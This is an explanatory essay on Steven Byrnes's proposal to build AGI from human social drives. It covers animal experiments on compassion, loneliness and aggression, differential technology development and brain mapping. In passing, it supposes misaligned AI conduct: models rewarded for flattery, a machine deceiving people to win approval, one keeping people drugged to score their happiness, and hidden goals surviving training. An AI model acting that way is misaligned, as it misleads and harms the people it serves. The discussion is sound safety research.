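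An experiment on rats supports some of this. Rats chirp when tickled, at a pitch too high for people to hear. In 2023 Natalie Gloveli, Michael Brecht and their colleagues found cells in the midbrain that responded to both tickling and play. When they blocked activity in that area, the rats played and chirped less. Marblestone describes Byrnes's laughter circuit as part of the hypothalamus, not the midbrain, though both areas belong to the Steering Subsystem. The experiment didn't test whether a Thought Assessor later extends laughter to jokes.

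In a comment on *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes reports the objection that this kind of learning should make someone who sees a spider in a basement afraid of everything her cortex was registering at the time, including the friend beside her and the fabric of her clothes. Byrnes replies that attention shifts about ten times a second and an innate reflex pulls it to the spider, so she is mostly thinking about the spider when the learning happens. Later experience can also remove false links, as it did with the lamp, but only if she keeps encountering the harmless thing. Someone who avoids basements after one bad scare may stay afraid of them for years.

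### Rewards inside a songbird's brain

Nobody has tested Byrnes's account of shame or laughter as a whole, but research on songbirds supports one of its important claims, that a brain can calculate a reward from something it has learned. A young male zebra finch memorizes an adult's song, then practises thousands of times until his own resembles it. He gets no food for a good note, so the signal that he has done well must come from inside his brain.

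In 2016 Vikram Gadagkar, Jesse Goldberg and their colleagues at Cornell recorded from dopamine cells in singing finches. They picked one syllable of each bird's song and played a distorting sound over it about half the time, so that the bird seemed to have sung it badly. The cells fired less than usual after a distorted syllable and more than usual when the syllable was not distorted.

The formula for prediction errors explains both responses. Suppose a clean syllable counts as 1 and a distorted one as 0. The bird has learned to expect 0.5 at that point in the song, so a clean syllable gives an error of 0.5 and a distorted one gives −0.5. For a syllable that the researchers never distort, the bird expects 1 and hears 1, so the error is 0.

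Two teams showed in 2018 that birds learn from this signal. They used light to control the dopamine fibres whenever a bird sang a syllable above or below a certain pitch, and over many repetitions the bird shifted its pitch accordingly. Goldberg's laboratory later found that when a male sang to a female, his dopamine cells responded less to his own mistakes and began to respond to her calls.

The finch's reward therefore depends on a memory of another bird's song and on the social situation. Marblestone suggests that the bird first builds something like a Thought Assessor for how well its song matches the adult's, then uses it to train its singing. This interpretation is reasonable, but evolution may have given songbirds a special circuit for comparing sounds, and shame may have no equivalent circuit.

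Fruit flies provide a hint that brains can train many assessors at once. A fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine cell, and each kind sends signals to its own compartments of the mushroom body, where the fly learns which smells to approach or avoid.

### From one's own feelings to other people's

A finch can copy a song without caring about anyone else, but compassion requires the Steering Subsystem to have a way to register how another individual feels. Byrnes proposed a mechanism for this in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024).

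Suppose Maya sees her friend Sam trip on the stairs. Innate detectors in her brainstem respond to his face, walk or voice and switch on a signal that means, roughly, "I am thinking about another person." Thought Assessors can switch on the same signal when Sam isn't there, for example when his name appears on her phone.

The signal turns Maya's attention to Sam and, for a fraction of a second, away from her own body. What she sees then activates her concept of pain. One of her Thought Assessors learned to respond to that concept when she herself was hurt, and it responds now. Because the person signal is on, the Steering Subsystem treats the response as information about Sam. A quick association between his face and the idea of pain is enough for this to happen, so Maya doesn't have to imagine his whole experience.

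What happens next depends on two more innate variables. One tracks whether the other person is a friend or an enemy. The other is physiological arousal, which tracks how much is at stake in the encounter. Byrnes draws the result as a circuit, but a rough formula gives the idea:

social reward = importance × friendliness × how the other person seems to feel

Friendliness and feeling run from −1 to 1, and importance from 0 to 1. Suppose Sam is in pain, so his feeling is −0.8, while Maya's friendliness towards him is 0.5 and the importance is 0.5. Her reward is the product of the three, 0.5 × 0.5 × −0.8 = −0.2, so seeing him hurt is unpleasant and she wants to help. If she hated him and her friendliness were −0.5, the reward would be +0.2 and she would enjoy seeing him hurt. Byrnes calls this mechanism the "compassion / spite circuit".

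Byrnes thinks the same circuit makes people want to be liked. It responds strongly to eye contact, and when Sam looks Maya in the eye, he is usually thinking about her. So Maya is most sensitive to Sam's feelings when they are likely to be about her, and she learns to seek his approval. Byrnes believes the desire to be liked is central to both following social norms and seeking status.

Studies of rats fit the general idea. Byrnes cites one experiment in which rats chose whichever arm of a T-shaped maze helped another rat, and another in which they freed a trapped rat only if they felt friendly towards it. In the second, by Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and her colleagues, rats helped strangers from a familiar strain but not from an unfamiliar one. Rats that had grown up with another strain helped that strain and not their own. Byrnes concedes that rats might do all this without the circuit he proposes.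 For example, they could find the other rat's happy squeak rewarding in itself.

He is much more confident about the innate detectors and the Thought Assessors than about the compassion / spite circuit, which he calls speculative and "oversimplified at best". The latest version, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), is still a preprint, and nobody has found the cells that he thinks mark others as friends or enemies. To look for the person signal, he proposes that neuroscientists find the brainstem cells that detect faces, trace where those cells send their signals, and study each of those places in turn.

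### Loneliness, mating and aggression in mice

Experiments on mice can show more directly what a social drive does, because researchers can switch the cells involved on and off. Catherine Dulac's laboratory separated mice from their companions for several days. When the mice met again, they spent much more time together than usual, as an animal eats more after a fast.

The researchers found two groups of cells in the medial preoptic nucleus of the hypothalamus. One was active while a mouse was alone, and the other became active when the mouse had company again. Mice avoided a place where the researchers switched on the isolation cells, which suggests the activity felt bad. Silencing the isolation cells made mice less eager for contact after isolation. Activating the reunion cells also reduced their eagerness, as though they had already had enough company.

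The mice judged whether they had company largely by touch. Mice that could see, hear and smell others through a divider still behaved as if they had been alone. Isolated mice also preferred a tunnel lined with soft cloth to a bare one. The drive evolved to keep mice together, but it seems to depend on a simple bodily signal that cloth can partly supply. An AI built with a similar drive might satisfy it with some equivalent of the cloth and stop seeking out people.

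Byrnes had guessed that the person signal comes from the same general part of the hypothalamus. The match only weakly supports his theory, since neuroscientists already knew that this area was important for social behaviour. Also, a lonely mouse seeks contact for its own relief, which is different from caring how the other mouse feels.

Marblestone also cites work from David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech that found a circuit combining an animal's internal drive with social contact to control mating. Earlier experiments there showed that activating a few cells can change how an animal treats others. In 2011 Dayu Lin, Anderson and their colleagues used light to activate cells in the ventromedial hypothalamus of male mice, which then attacked males, females and even an inflated glove. In 2021 Tomomi Karigo and other members of the laboratory activated a different group of cells, in the preoptic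 area, while a male was attacking another male. The attacker stopped fighting and began to court the other male.

These results suggest that engineers might be able to copy some drives and leave out others. But the 2011 study also found that cells active during fighting are mixed in with cells active during mating, so separating two drives in a real brain may be difficult.

### Building the drives into a machine

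In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, Byrnes describes two ways to make a brain-like AGI safe. For a "controlled AGI", the designers choose what the machine should try to do, such as invent a better solar cell without causing a catastrophe, and then use rewards and other methods to give it that goal. For a "social-instinct AGI", they give it edited versions of the drives behind human kindness and let its goals develop from those. The designers might not know exactly what those goals are, and their confidence in the AGI comes from understanding how the goals formed.

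Byrnes is somewhat more optimistic about giving an AGI social instincts than about controlling it, because people do sometimes become kind and nature has no example of a controlled AGI. He wants researchers to work on both approaches. A controlled AGI might behave better in situations its designers hadn't foreseen if it also had some concern for people. The designers of a social-instinct AGI would still want to inspect its goals while testing it.

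The social-instinct approach takes principles from the brain and doesn't require a copy of any particular person. Engineers would give the machine detectors for human faces and voices, Thought Assessors that extend the detectors' signals to learned concepts, and a reward function that makes human suffering count as bad. If the formula above were right, they could also change the design to stop friendliness from falling below zero, so the machine would never enjoy an enemy's pain. *Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) expands on the compassionate side of the circuit, which Byrnes calls "Sympathy Reward".

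Strengthening compassion might be harder. If one circuit produces both compassion and the desire to be liked, strengthening it could make a machine care more about people and also flatter them more. Byrnes thinks compassion and schadenfreude are separable but expects side effects from editing them, and other good and bad drives may be impossible to separate.

Geoffrey Hinton has suggested maternal instinct as a model for AI safety, because it lets a helpless baby control a much more capable mother. Marblestone thinks Byrnes's framework could turn this idea into a real, if speculative, research programme. For example, he suggests comparing the steering circuits of related species with different social instincts.

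Research on voles shows both the promise and the difficulty of such comparisons. Prairie voles form lasting pairs, and meadow voles usually don't. In 2004 Miranda Lim, Larry Young and their colleagues added extra receptors for the hormone vasopressin to one part of the brain in male meadow voles, and the males began to prefer a familiar partner. Scientists also thought that prairie voles needed receptors for a related hormone, oxytocin, to form pairs. But in 2023 Kristen Berendzen and her colleagues bred prairie voles without those receptors, and the voles still formed pairs. An engineer who had modeled a machine's loyalty on the earlier oxytocin finding would have had to redo the design.

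### Would humanlike drives be enough?

People with normal social instincts start wars and cheat their business partners. Like Mineault and colleagues, Byrnes wants engineers to leave out the harmful drives, but this only partly answers the objection, because compassion itself can be selective. The rats that ignored unfamiliar strains showed this, and a person may harm strangers to help the family she loves. Byrnes also expects competition to favour ruthless, selfish machines over generous ones.

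Some people seem to feel little compassion, which supports Byrnes's view that a capable mind doesn't automatically care about others. In 2005 Essi Viding and her colleagues studied seven-year-old twins and attributed about two-thirds of the difference between extremely callous children and the rest to genetic influences. This is some evidence for an innate contribution, although the study couldn't identify the circuits involved. It also suggests that fairly small changes can weaken the drives, but engineers don't yet know which changes.

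A good upbringing wouldn't make up for missing innate drives. Byrnes points out that people have raised wolves and chimpanzees with great affection, sometimes with terrible results. Experience would still matter for a machine with the right drives, as it does for children, shown by the harm done to those in Romanian orphanages. But a brain-like AGI would keep learning after it left its training environment, and its designers couldn't control what it learned from then on.

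The drives might also have different effects in a much more capable machine. Byrnes notes that we could predict an AGI's behaviour by looking at people if it were like a human in every respect, but it will have a different childhood, an imperfect copy of human instincts and perhaps ten times as many virtual neurons. He also sees no obvious link between intelligence and kindness in people. His examples are the mathematician Emmy Noether, who was brilliant and, as far as he can tell, good, and William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor and spent his later years promoting racist theories.

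Even compassion could be dangerous in a powerful machine. A machine rewarded for how happy people seem could get a high score by keeping everyone permanently drugged. Human parents rarely consider doing this to their children, partly because they also care what their children want and what other people would think of them. A machine might need several drives in the right balance, and nobody knows what that balance is. Byrnes thinks designers would need a textbook-length theory of how drives and experience combine, which nobody has written. Interpretability and tests in a closed environment could add evidence, but he doubts they would be enough on their own.

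Most of this may be irrelevant to language models, as Marblestone acknowledges. Developers have found another way to connect rewards to learned concepts. They ask people which of two answers is better, train a network to predict such choices, and use its predictions to reward the language model. Like a Thought Assessor, the network learns to predict an outside judgement, but that judgement comes from human raters instead of a hypothalamus. The method can also reward flattery, because people often prefer answers that agree with them. Byrnes's work on approval might help explain that failure. That work would matter much more if developers switched to machines that kept learning from their own rewards for years.

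### Which drives would make AI more capable?

Marblestone ends his Asterisk essay with a "sweet lesson", a reply to Sutton's "bitter lesson". He says that brains contain teachers as well as learners, and he wants researchers to find those teachers and learn from them. He presents this mainly as a route to alignment, but the training signals he considers underexplored could also make a learner more capable.

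Evolution couldn't train animals by rewarding only survival and reproduction, because those results come too late. A young animal, for example, must learn to avoid predators before one catches it. In Marblestone's account, evolution therefore added rewards for intermediate steps, such as exploring, playing and staying close to a parent.

AI developers have met the same problem in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must climb ladders and dodge a skull before scoring any points. DeepMind's 2015 program, which did well on many other games, scored zero. In 2018 Yuri Burda and his colleagues at OpenAI gave a program an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar screens:

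total reward = game reward + bonus × novelty

To measure novelty, they trained one network to predict the output of a second, fixed network for each screen. The prediction was poor for screens the program had rarely seen and improved as those screens became familiar. The program scored about 8,000 points on average, compared with about 4,700 for a typical human player.

Curiosity is hard to program, however. A program that only seeks surprises can get stuck in front of a television showing random images, because it can never predict the next one. People soon get bored with such images. If neuroscientists discovered how the brain distinguishes learnable patterns from noise, developers could use the finding to train a system for almost any purpose. The finding would therefore be capability-oriented, even if it concerned the Steering Subsystem.

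Attention to other people could also help a machine learn. Marblestone describes a 2012 computer model by Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman that began with a simple innate cue, one object setting another in motion. The model used this cue to learn what hands look like. It then learned to judge where people were looking by assuming that they tend to look at their hands when they handle something. A child who can follow an adult's gaze can work out what the adult is naming or doing, so the social drive behind this mainly helps the child learn faster.

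The table gives a rough judgement of what copying each drive into a brain-like AGI would do.

| Drive | Gain in capability | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | Large, especially when other rewards are rare | Could distract the machine from what people want |
| Play | Moderate, through cheap practice of new skills | Small, unless it learns to play gently |
| Attention to faces and speech | Moderate to large, through language and imitation | Useful only if other drives make it care about people |
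| Desire for approval | Moderate, through learning from people it admires | Mixed: it may follow norms, or deceive people to impress them |
| Desire for company | Small | Uncertain, since it could seek contact for its own sake |
| Compassion | Small | Potentially large |
| Spite | Small | Harmful |

Compassion is the strongest candidate for a drive that mainly helps safety, but it has two parts: recognising that someone else is in pain, and finding that pain unpleasant. A con artist, who is better off without the second, still needs the first. Studying how the brain reads other people's feelings could therefore also help developers build more persuasive AI. The gain in capability might be modest now, since language models can already recognise many emotions from text.

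Thought Assessors can also serve any goal. A method for attaching innate rewards to learned concepts would help a developer make a machine care about people, but it would work just as well for making one pursue market share or military victory. The part of Byrnes's programme that most clearly favours safety is the narrower attempt to find out what the brain computes when someone else's suffering feels bad.

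Byrnes believes that children learn quickly mainly because of the cortex's learning algorithm rather than Marblestone's specialized training signals. If so, the other drives would matter less for capability. Developers might then find curiosity and social attention fairly easy to approximate, and copying the brain's versions would add little.

Researchers may also find it hard to study compassion without learning about other drives. In 2021, Mehran Ahmadlou and his colleagues reported that activating certain cells in the zona incerta made mice investigate new objects and unfamiliar mice more eagerly. The zona incerta is next to the hypothalamus, so a laboratory that searched this area for the source of compassion could easily find circuits for curiosity too.

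## Does it matter which part of the brain is understood first?

Knowledge about compassion would help the builders of a brain-like AGI only if they had it in time. If neuroscientists discovered the cortex's learning algorithm ten years before they understood human drives, engineers could spend those ten years building very capable machines without knowing how to make them care about people. Byrnes thinks neuroscience is heading for something like this, and he wants researchers to understand human drives first.

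### Differential technology development

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), proposed the general idea behind Byrnes's argument. He thought nobody could reliably ban a technology with large commercial potential, because too many countries and companies could develop it. A ban that is sometimes broken may be good enough for chemicals that destroy ozone, but a single violation could be fatal if the product is a tiny machine that copies itself in the wild.

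Governments and funders can still influence how fast technologies arrive, and sometimes which arrives first. Bostrom therefore recommended differential technology development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones. In biology, for example, it would mean having vaccines and disease sensors ready before anyone develops new biological weapons.

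Bostrom also asked whether developing one technology first would make the next one safer. He argued that a superintelligence could help people defend themselves against dangerous nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safe. Similar reasoning about the brain supports Byrnes's order. Knowing how drives work could make a powerful learning algorithm less dangerous. An AGI built from that algorithm might help scientists understand drives, but they would have to rely on it before they knew how to make it trustworthy.

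Other writers have extended Bostrom's idea from technology to knowledge in general, which would include a theory of the hypothalamus. The EA Forum's *Differential progress* defines this broader version as speeding up progress that reduces risk and slowing progress that increases it.

### Byrnes's argument

Byrnes applied this idea to neuroscience in 2023. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The large-scale learning algorithms of the cortex and related regions are the main source of human intelligence. Once people understand them, somebody will start building AGI almost immediately.
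2. The builders will have to choose the AGI's drives. If nobody knows how human social drives work, even builders who want a compassionate machine won't know how to make one.
3. A very capable machine with no compassion could be catastrophic.
4. The later AGI arrives, the more time researchers have to work on making it safe.
5. Neuroscientists should therefore understand the drives first and the cortex as late as possible, ideally with a very long gap between them.

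The reason to understand the cortex "as late as possible" is that extra time is valuable. If only the order mattered, understanding the drives shortly before the cortex would be enough.

Delay also has risks. Byrnes mentions engineered pandemics and a war that destroys Taiwan's chip factories, but thinks extra time for safety research matters more than any other change he can foresee. Bostrom's paper gives a reason to disagree, since a superintelligence that arrived early could help with such dangers. As an invented example, suppose each year of delay carried a 0.1% risk of a catastrophe that a safe AGI would have prevented, and each extra year of research cut the risk from AGI itself by 0.5 percentage points. Waiting would then be safer, but nobody knows the real figures.

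The claim that builders couldn't produce compassion without neuroscience may also be wrong. They could experiment with weaker versions of the learning algorithm and might find a good reward function by trial and error, much as developers of language models came to rely on human ratings. Marblestone and Payne criticize this approach as working in the dark, and say that training on ratings seems to leave a model's hidden goals unchanged.

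### Are researchers closer to understanding the cortex?

Byrnes has the impression that nearly all the best researchers with a gift for algorithms currently work on learning. He thinks they are interested in the hypothalamus and brainstem only where these connect directly to the learning algorithms, as the dopamine cells and the inferior olive do.

This would be hard to check from published budgets, because funding agencies usually sort neuroscience by disease or method, but the best-known large project fits it. In 2016 IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, launched a programme of about $100 million to map a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex and use the results to improve machine learning. By contrast, nobody has mapped a mammal's complete reward circuitry.

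Neuroscientists as a whole don't neglect the hypothalamus, though. They study its role in hunger, and Catherine Dulac won a $3 million Breakthrough Prize for her work on parenting circuits in mice. Byrnes's claim is narrower, because it concerns people who could turn such findings into algorithms. Someone could test it by counting how many talks at a few computational neuroscience conferences address how the brain calculates a reward.

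He also claims that the cortex is easier to understand. If every cortical area runs roughly the same algorithm, researchers have to work out only one, whereas the hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of unrelated circuits. The cell-type counts that Chen and Macosko discuss support this contrast.

But a single problem can be harder than hundreds of small ones. Neuroscientists have published a huge number of papers on the cortex, yet Byrnes says in *My AGI safety research* (2025) that nobody knows how its learning algorithm works. Research on drives has produced clearer results, including the mouse experiments on loneliness and aggression.

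Safety researchers also need to understand only some of the circuits. But the social circuits may be among the hardest to understand, since scientists can't experiment on human brains as they do on mice. Byrnes also worries that human social drives may differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees. So it is unclear which problem is easier. Byrnes has better grounds for saying that too few people with the right skills work on drives.

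### An example with invented dates

Most research on drives would reveal something about learning too, so a funder has to compare the two effects. Suppose that without her help, neuroscientists would understand the cortex in 2040 and human drives in 2050, and that AGI would follow as soon as they understood the cortex. She can pay for Project A, Project B or neither.

| | Cortex understood | Drives understood | Gap | Arrival of AGI |
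|---|---|---|---|---|
| No project | 2040 | 2050 | 10 years | 2040 |
| Project A | 2039 | 2046 | 7 years | 1 year sooner |
| Project B | 2037 | 2047 | 10 years | 3 years sooner |

Both projects speed up research on drives by several years. Project B speeds up research on the cortex just as much, so the period when the cortex is understood but drives are not stays the same length and begins three years earlier.

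Let g be the harm from each year of that gap, and t the harm from losing a year of preparation before AGI. Then:

net benefit = g × (years cut from the gap) − t × (years by which AGI comes sooner)

Project A scores 3g − t, so it is better than no project only if the funder thinks losing a year of preparation is less than three times as bad as another year of the gap. Project B scores −3t, so it is worse than no project if preparation time has any value. If she thinks the two harms are equal, a project is better than nothing only if it brings forward an understanding of the drives by more than twice as many years as an understanding of the cortex.

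The formula assumes that every year of the gap does the same harm. If the first AGI without compassion caused a catastrophe within months, it would make no difference whether scientists were seven or ten years away from understanding the drives. Project A would only bring the catastrophe forward by a year.

Even then, the funder has a reason to consider Project A, because the dates are uncertain. Suppose the gap follows a bell curve with a mean of ten years and a standard deviation of ten years. Neuroscientists then have a 16% chance of understanding the drives first. Project A shortens the mean gap to seven years and raises this chance to 24%, while Project B leaves it at 16%. The funder would have to decide whether eight percentage points are worth a year of preparation. She must also believe that developers would use the knowledge and that it would work in a machine.

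### If AGI arrives by another route

Neither date would matter much if language models became AGI in 2032. Byrnes doubts that they will, but if they can, he expects it to happen too soon for any other research programme to make a difference.

A funder who thinks there is a 50% chance of this should halve both the good and the harm she expects from Project A. Apart from the project's cost, that doesn't change whether it is better than nothing. But it makes the project less attractive compared with safety work on language models, which would be useful in exactly the cases where Project A would not.

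Engineers might also reinvent the cortex's algorithm without help from neuroscientists. In his 2025 review, Byrnes says someone will eventually either reverse-engineer it or invent something similar. If engineers are likely to reinvent it on their own, neuroscientists can't delay it much by not studying the cortex. They would still have a strong reason to study drives, because a machine built on a reinvented algorithm would also need a reward function.

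### If someone else would do the work anyway

If a neuroscientist stops studying the cortex, another laboratory may make the same discovery six months after she would have. In that case, her decision delays AGI by six months at most. Economists and charity researchers call this replaceability, and it limits the credit or blame anyone can take for a discovery that others were about to make.

The argument from replaceability applies much less to research that few people do. Imagine that 100 equally good laboratories study learning in the cortex and only five study social drives. If one laboratory switches from the cortex to social drives, effort on the cortex falls by 1% and effort on drives rises by 20%. So if Byrnes is right about where the talent is, replaceability weakens his case for holding back research on the cortex but strengthens his case for moving people to research on drives.

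Laboratories are not fully interchangeable, because a few have much better ideas or equipment than the rest. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* also considers the possibility that Flourish or another group will already have worked out the dangerous algorithms, in which case a second project could add little dangerous information. However, most laboratories don't know what a private company has discovered, and anyone who wants to do the work first has a motive to believe that someone else will do it anyway.

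### Medical benefits

Slowing research on the cortex could hurt patients. Chen and Macosko report that genetic studies trace much of the inherited risk of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder to cells in the cortex and striatum. Alzheimer's disease destroys cells in the hippocampus and cortex. A funder who ignored these illnesses to delay AGI would accept a fairly certain harm to avoid a speculative one.

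Much medical research doesn't require discovering the brain's learning algorithm, though. A scientist can study why cells die in Alzheimer's disease, or how a risk gene changes a synapse, without explaining how a healthy cortex learns to recognise a face. A cautious funder could keep paying for this work and decline only projects meant mainly to extract an algorithm for AI.

Research on drives has medical benefits of its own. Most drugs for psychosis and depression act on dopamine, serotonin and similar signals from the Steering Subsystem. GLP-1 drugs, which doctors prescribe for diabetes and obesity, have also shown promise against addiction. Hundreds of cell populations in the Steering Subsystem carry the receptor these drugs act on.

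Chen and Macosko suggest that doctors may also be missing damage there. A disease could cause symptoms by killing a few hundred neurons in a group of only a few thousand, and the usual ways of counting cells would not detect so small a loss. These benefits are a much stronger reason to do more research on drives than to do less research on the cortex.

### Can anyone predict the effects?

Unlike the funder in the example, real funders don't know how far each project would move each date. In 1959, nobody could have known that recordings from the visual cortex of cats would help inspire a method for reading handwritten digits thirty years later. Byrnes accepts that such forecasts are deeply uncertain and hopes only to do better than chance.

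Judging projects slightly better than chance brings little benefit. If a funder is right 60% of the time about whether a project helps or harms, and her mistakes do as much harm as her successes do good, her expected benefit is 0.6 − 0.4, or 20% of what it would be if she were always right. She should save strong action for projects where the good far outweighs the harm, or the reverse.

Small errors can also reverse the answer. Suppose Project A was meant to study compassion but revealed how the brain ties learned concepts to drives, and this brought our understanding of the cortex forward by four years instead of one. The gap would be ten years again and AGI would arrive in 2036, so Project A would be worse than Project B. A funder could reduce this risk by paying for the work in stages and checking what each stage revealed about learning.

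### Should researchers publish learning algorithms?

The Thousand Brains Project, which grew out of Jeff Hawkins's company Numenta, builds software called Monty based on a theory of the cortex. It publishes its code under a licence that lets anyone use it, and it puts recordings of its research meetings online well before the ideas reach the software. Viviane Clay gives the reasons for this in *On the risks and benefits of open-sourcing*. She thinks it's hopeless to try to keep a powerful technology away from malicious people. She also argues that openness lets outsiders find faults, build defences and warn policymakers, and that it stops a few companies from controlling the technology. She adds that "someone will do it" because the brain is a blueprint that everyone can see.

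A member of the project's forum replied that people had made the same case for earlier AI tools. The member argued that face recognition mostly served those with the most resources, that voice-cloning programs helped criminals, and that free robot software would do little for people who can't afford robots. Clay agreed that openness doesn't solve every problem, and said that Monty is still far from being able to replace anyone's job.

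Her argument is reasonable for Monty as it is now. But it is mainly about who should control the technology, while Byrnes worries that nobody will know how to make it safe. If the project succeeded before anyone understood human drives, publishing the work would give everyone a machine that no one knew how to make compassionate. Publishing is also hard to undo because, as Bostrom wrote of technology in general, once many people share a secret, it becomes extremely hard to stop it spreading.

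Some AI safety researchers are more guarded. Conjecture, an AI company, expected that some of its alignment research would reveal ways to make AI more capable. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* requires staff to mark every project as secret, private or public. They may share secret projects only with selected individuals and private ones only with selected groups. Byrnes publishes most of his work but has said there is a small chance that the full explanation of social instincts will include something he wouldn't want to publish because it could bring AGI closer.

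*We summarized the top info hazard articles* suggests asking how likely other people are to find the same idea. If they probably will, secrecy achieves little, and it may be better to control how people use the idea. If they probably won't, the discoverer should think harder about how dangerous the idea is and whether to withhold it. A laboratory would have little reason for secrecy if it were one of ten testing the same rule for synapses, but much more if it had found an unexpected rule and seen it work in software.

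Far more people work on making AI capable than on making it safe, and safety researchers disagree about whether this favours secrecy. Some think it does, because most of the people who use a published idea will use it to build more powerful systems. Others reply that capabilities research will progress anyway, while safety research is too small a field to hide results from its own members. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that knowledge about AGI tends to leak, and that a group isolated enough to prevent leaks probably couldn't solve alignment alone. The argument for secrecy is stronger for a learning algorithm than for a finding about compassion, which safety researchers need and which would contribute less to capability.

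Neuroscientists could also publish for other neuroscientists without explaining to AI engineers how to use the results. *Confusion about neuroscience/cognitive science as a danger* asks whether people should stop translating insights about the brain for AI, and suggests that social instincts are still worth studying for alignment. Leaving out the explanations might slow engineers down a little, but they can read the journals, and language models can now search and summarise thousands of papers for them.

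A university laboratory would struggle to follow a policy like Conjecture's. Its doctoral students need publications to get jobs, and the US National Institutes of Health requires the researchers it funds to make their papers free to read as soon as journals publish them. A scientist who didn't want to release a learning algorithm would do better to choose a different question than to try to keep the answer secret.

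## Do brain maps reveal learning algorithms or innate drives?

Scientists who want to study drives without speeding up AI need methods that reveal more about drives than about learning. Byrnes thinks brain mapping is one such method. He argued in 2023 that researchers would learn a great deal about the hypothalamus and brainstem from a connectome, a map of a nervous system's neurons and their connections, but only a little about how the cortex learns. If he is right, cheaper maps would help safety more than capability, even if everyone could download them.

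### How scientists make a connectome

To map a brain, researchers usually stain a dead animal's brain with heavy metals, set it in resin and cut it into slices about a thousandth as thick as a hair, according to *From Pixels to Minds* (Jain and Lichtman, 2026). They photograph each slice with an electron microscope, because many axons are too thin for an ordinary light microscope to tell apart. Some laboratories instead photograph the top of an uncut block, shave off a thin layer and photograph the block again.

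Software then lines up the pictures and follows each cell from one to the next. Google's program starts at a single pixel and works outwards to find the object's other pixels (*A connectomics milestone*, Januszewski and Jain, 2026). Programs like this sometimes split one axon into two or merge two into one.

If a program followed an axon correctly from one slice to the next 99.99% of the time, it would get through 25,000 slices without a mistake only about 8% of the time. People therefore have to check and correct the tracing, a step called proofreading. Balwit's *Barcoding Brains* (2025) attributes about 95% of the cost of the 2024 fly brain map to proofreading.

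E11 Bio, a non-profit research group in California, wants to avoid both the electron microscope and most of the proofreading. Its staff soak brain tissue in a gel similar to the absorbent material in nappies. When they add water, the gel swells and stretches the tissue evenly, so a light microscope can show much finer detail.

E11 also labels the neurons while the animal is alive. Harmless viruses carry genes for a set of protein tags into the brain, and each neuron makes a random subset of them. With 17 tags, each present or absent, there are about 131,000 (2^17) possible combinations. If two pieces of axon on either side of a gap carry the same combination, the software can join them without a person's help.

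### What a map leaves out

A connectome shows one brain at one moment. Researchers destroy the brain to map it, so they can't map the same animal before and after it learns something. They can count synapses and measure their size, but as *Connectomes* (Kyllmann and Keesey, 2026) points out, synapse counts don't translate directly into how strongly one cell affects another.

Most maps also omit the brain's chemistry. A neurotransmitter's effect depends on the receiving cell's receptors, and an electron microscope can't identify most receptors. Neurons also release neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that can drift to cells the neuron has no synapse with. Glia, the brain's other main family of cells, help to form, remove and regulate synapses, but maps of neurons usually don't show what the glia are doing.

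In 2023 Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and their colleagues at Princeton activated the neurons of the worm *C. elegans* one at a time and watched how the others responded. The signals often spread differently from predictions based on the wiring, partly because of chemicals released outside synapses.

The missing chemistry is a bigger problem for Byrnes than for someone looking for the cortex's algorithm, because the hypothalamus relies heavily on neuropeptides such as oxytocin and vasopressin. A map of the wiring alone might not have shown the extra vasopressin receptors that changed the behaviour of male meadow voles in the 2004 experiment. E11 hopes to fill part of this gap, and Convergent Research's *E11 Bio* page lists molecular information among the group's targets.

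### Trained parameters and inherited circuits

Byrnes's argument depends on what researchers can learn from a synapse in each region. Suppose a map of an adult's cortex shows a synapse with a strength of 0.8. It may have reached that strength after a single frightening event or in 80 steps of 0.01. Dopamine may have controlled the change, or the two cells may simply have been active together. The map shows only the final strength, which is a trained parameter, so the researcher has to guess the procedure that produced it.

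In the hypothalamus and brainstem, the connections themselves may explain an innate drive. According to Byrnes, evolution built the path from a mouse's thirst circuits to its dopamine cells, and that path is much the same in every mouse. One good map could therefore help show why a thirsty mouse finds water rewarding.

A whole-brain map would also cover the other innate circuits at once, including many that researchers have rarely traced because they have no obvious link to a disease. But Byrnes expects another map to add little about the cortex, because he thinks hundreds of thousands of papers already cover its structure. He accepts that any map would still need a lot of interpretation and many follow-up experiments.

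### What the worm and fly maps have taught

The fly maps give Byrnes's argument its best support. Kyllmann and Keesey describe how researchers used a fly map to find two visual pathways that carry information about fly-sized objects. Each pathway can shut off the other, so together they act as a switch. Neurons that promote aggression connect to this switch, which suggested that a fly's internal state could determine which pathway stays active. Researchers then used light to make flies aggressive and found that the behaviour did depend on the switch. The map had helped them find part of an innate social circuit that recordings alone had not revealed.

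In September 2026, Google and the Janelia research campus published a complete map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, which lets researchers compare the sexes. *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain*, in The New Indian Express, reports that about 90% of the neurons found only in males use one of two genes that help determine a fly's sex. Experience is unlikely to have created those neurons, so they are promising places to look for the drives behind courtship and fighting.

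Another group used the wiring of the fly's visual system to build an artificial network. They fixed which cells connect to which, then trained the remaining settings until the network could detect motion. Many of its units came to respond like the corresponding cells in real flies, although training used no recordings from those cells. But *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (2026) reports that in the best version, one type of cell responded more strongly to dark edges than to bright ones, when it should have done the opposite. The researchers corrected it with settings from the second-best version. The wiring therefore doesn't fully determine what the cells do, even in a largely innate circuit.

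The worm is a reason not to expect too much from brain maps. It has only about 300 neurons, and scientists published its connectome in 1986 after more than a decade of work. Yet Jain and Lichtman write that a grand synthesis of its genes, wiring and behaviour is still elusive. Byrnes's argument suggests that a map should be most useful for an animal like this, because most of its behaviour is innate. Researchers did not map eight more worms until 2021, and they found that the worms' wiring partly differed even though they were genetically identical.

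### What the mouse cortex map has taught

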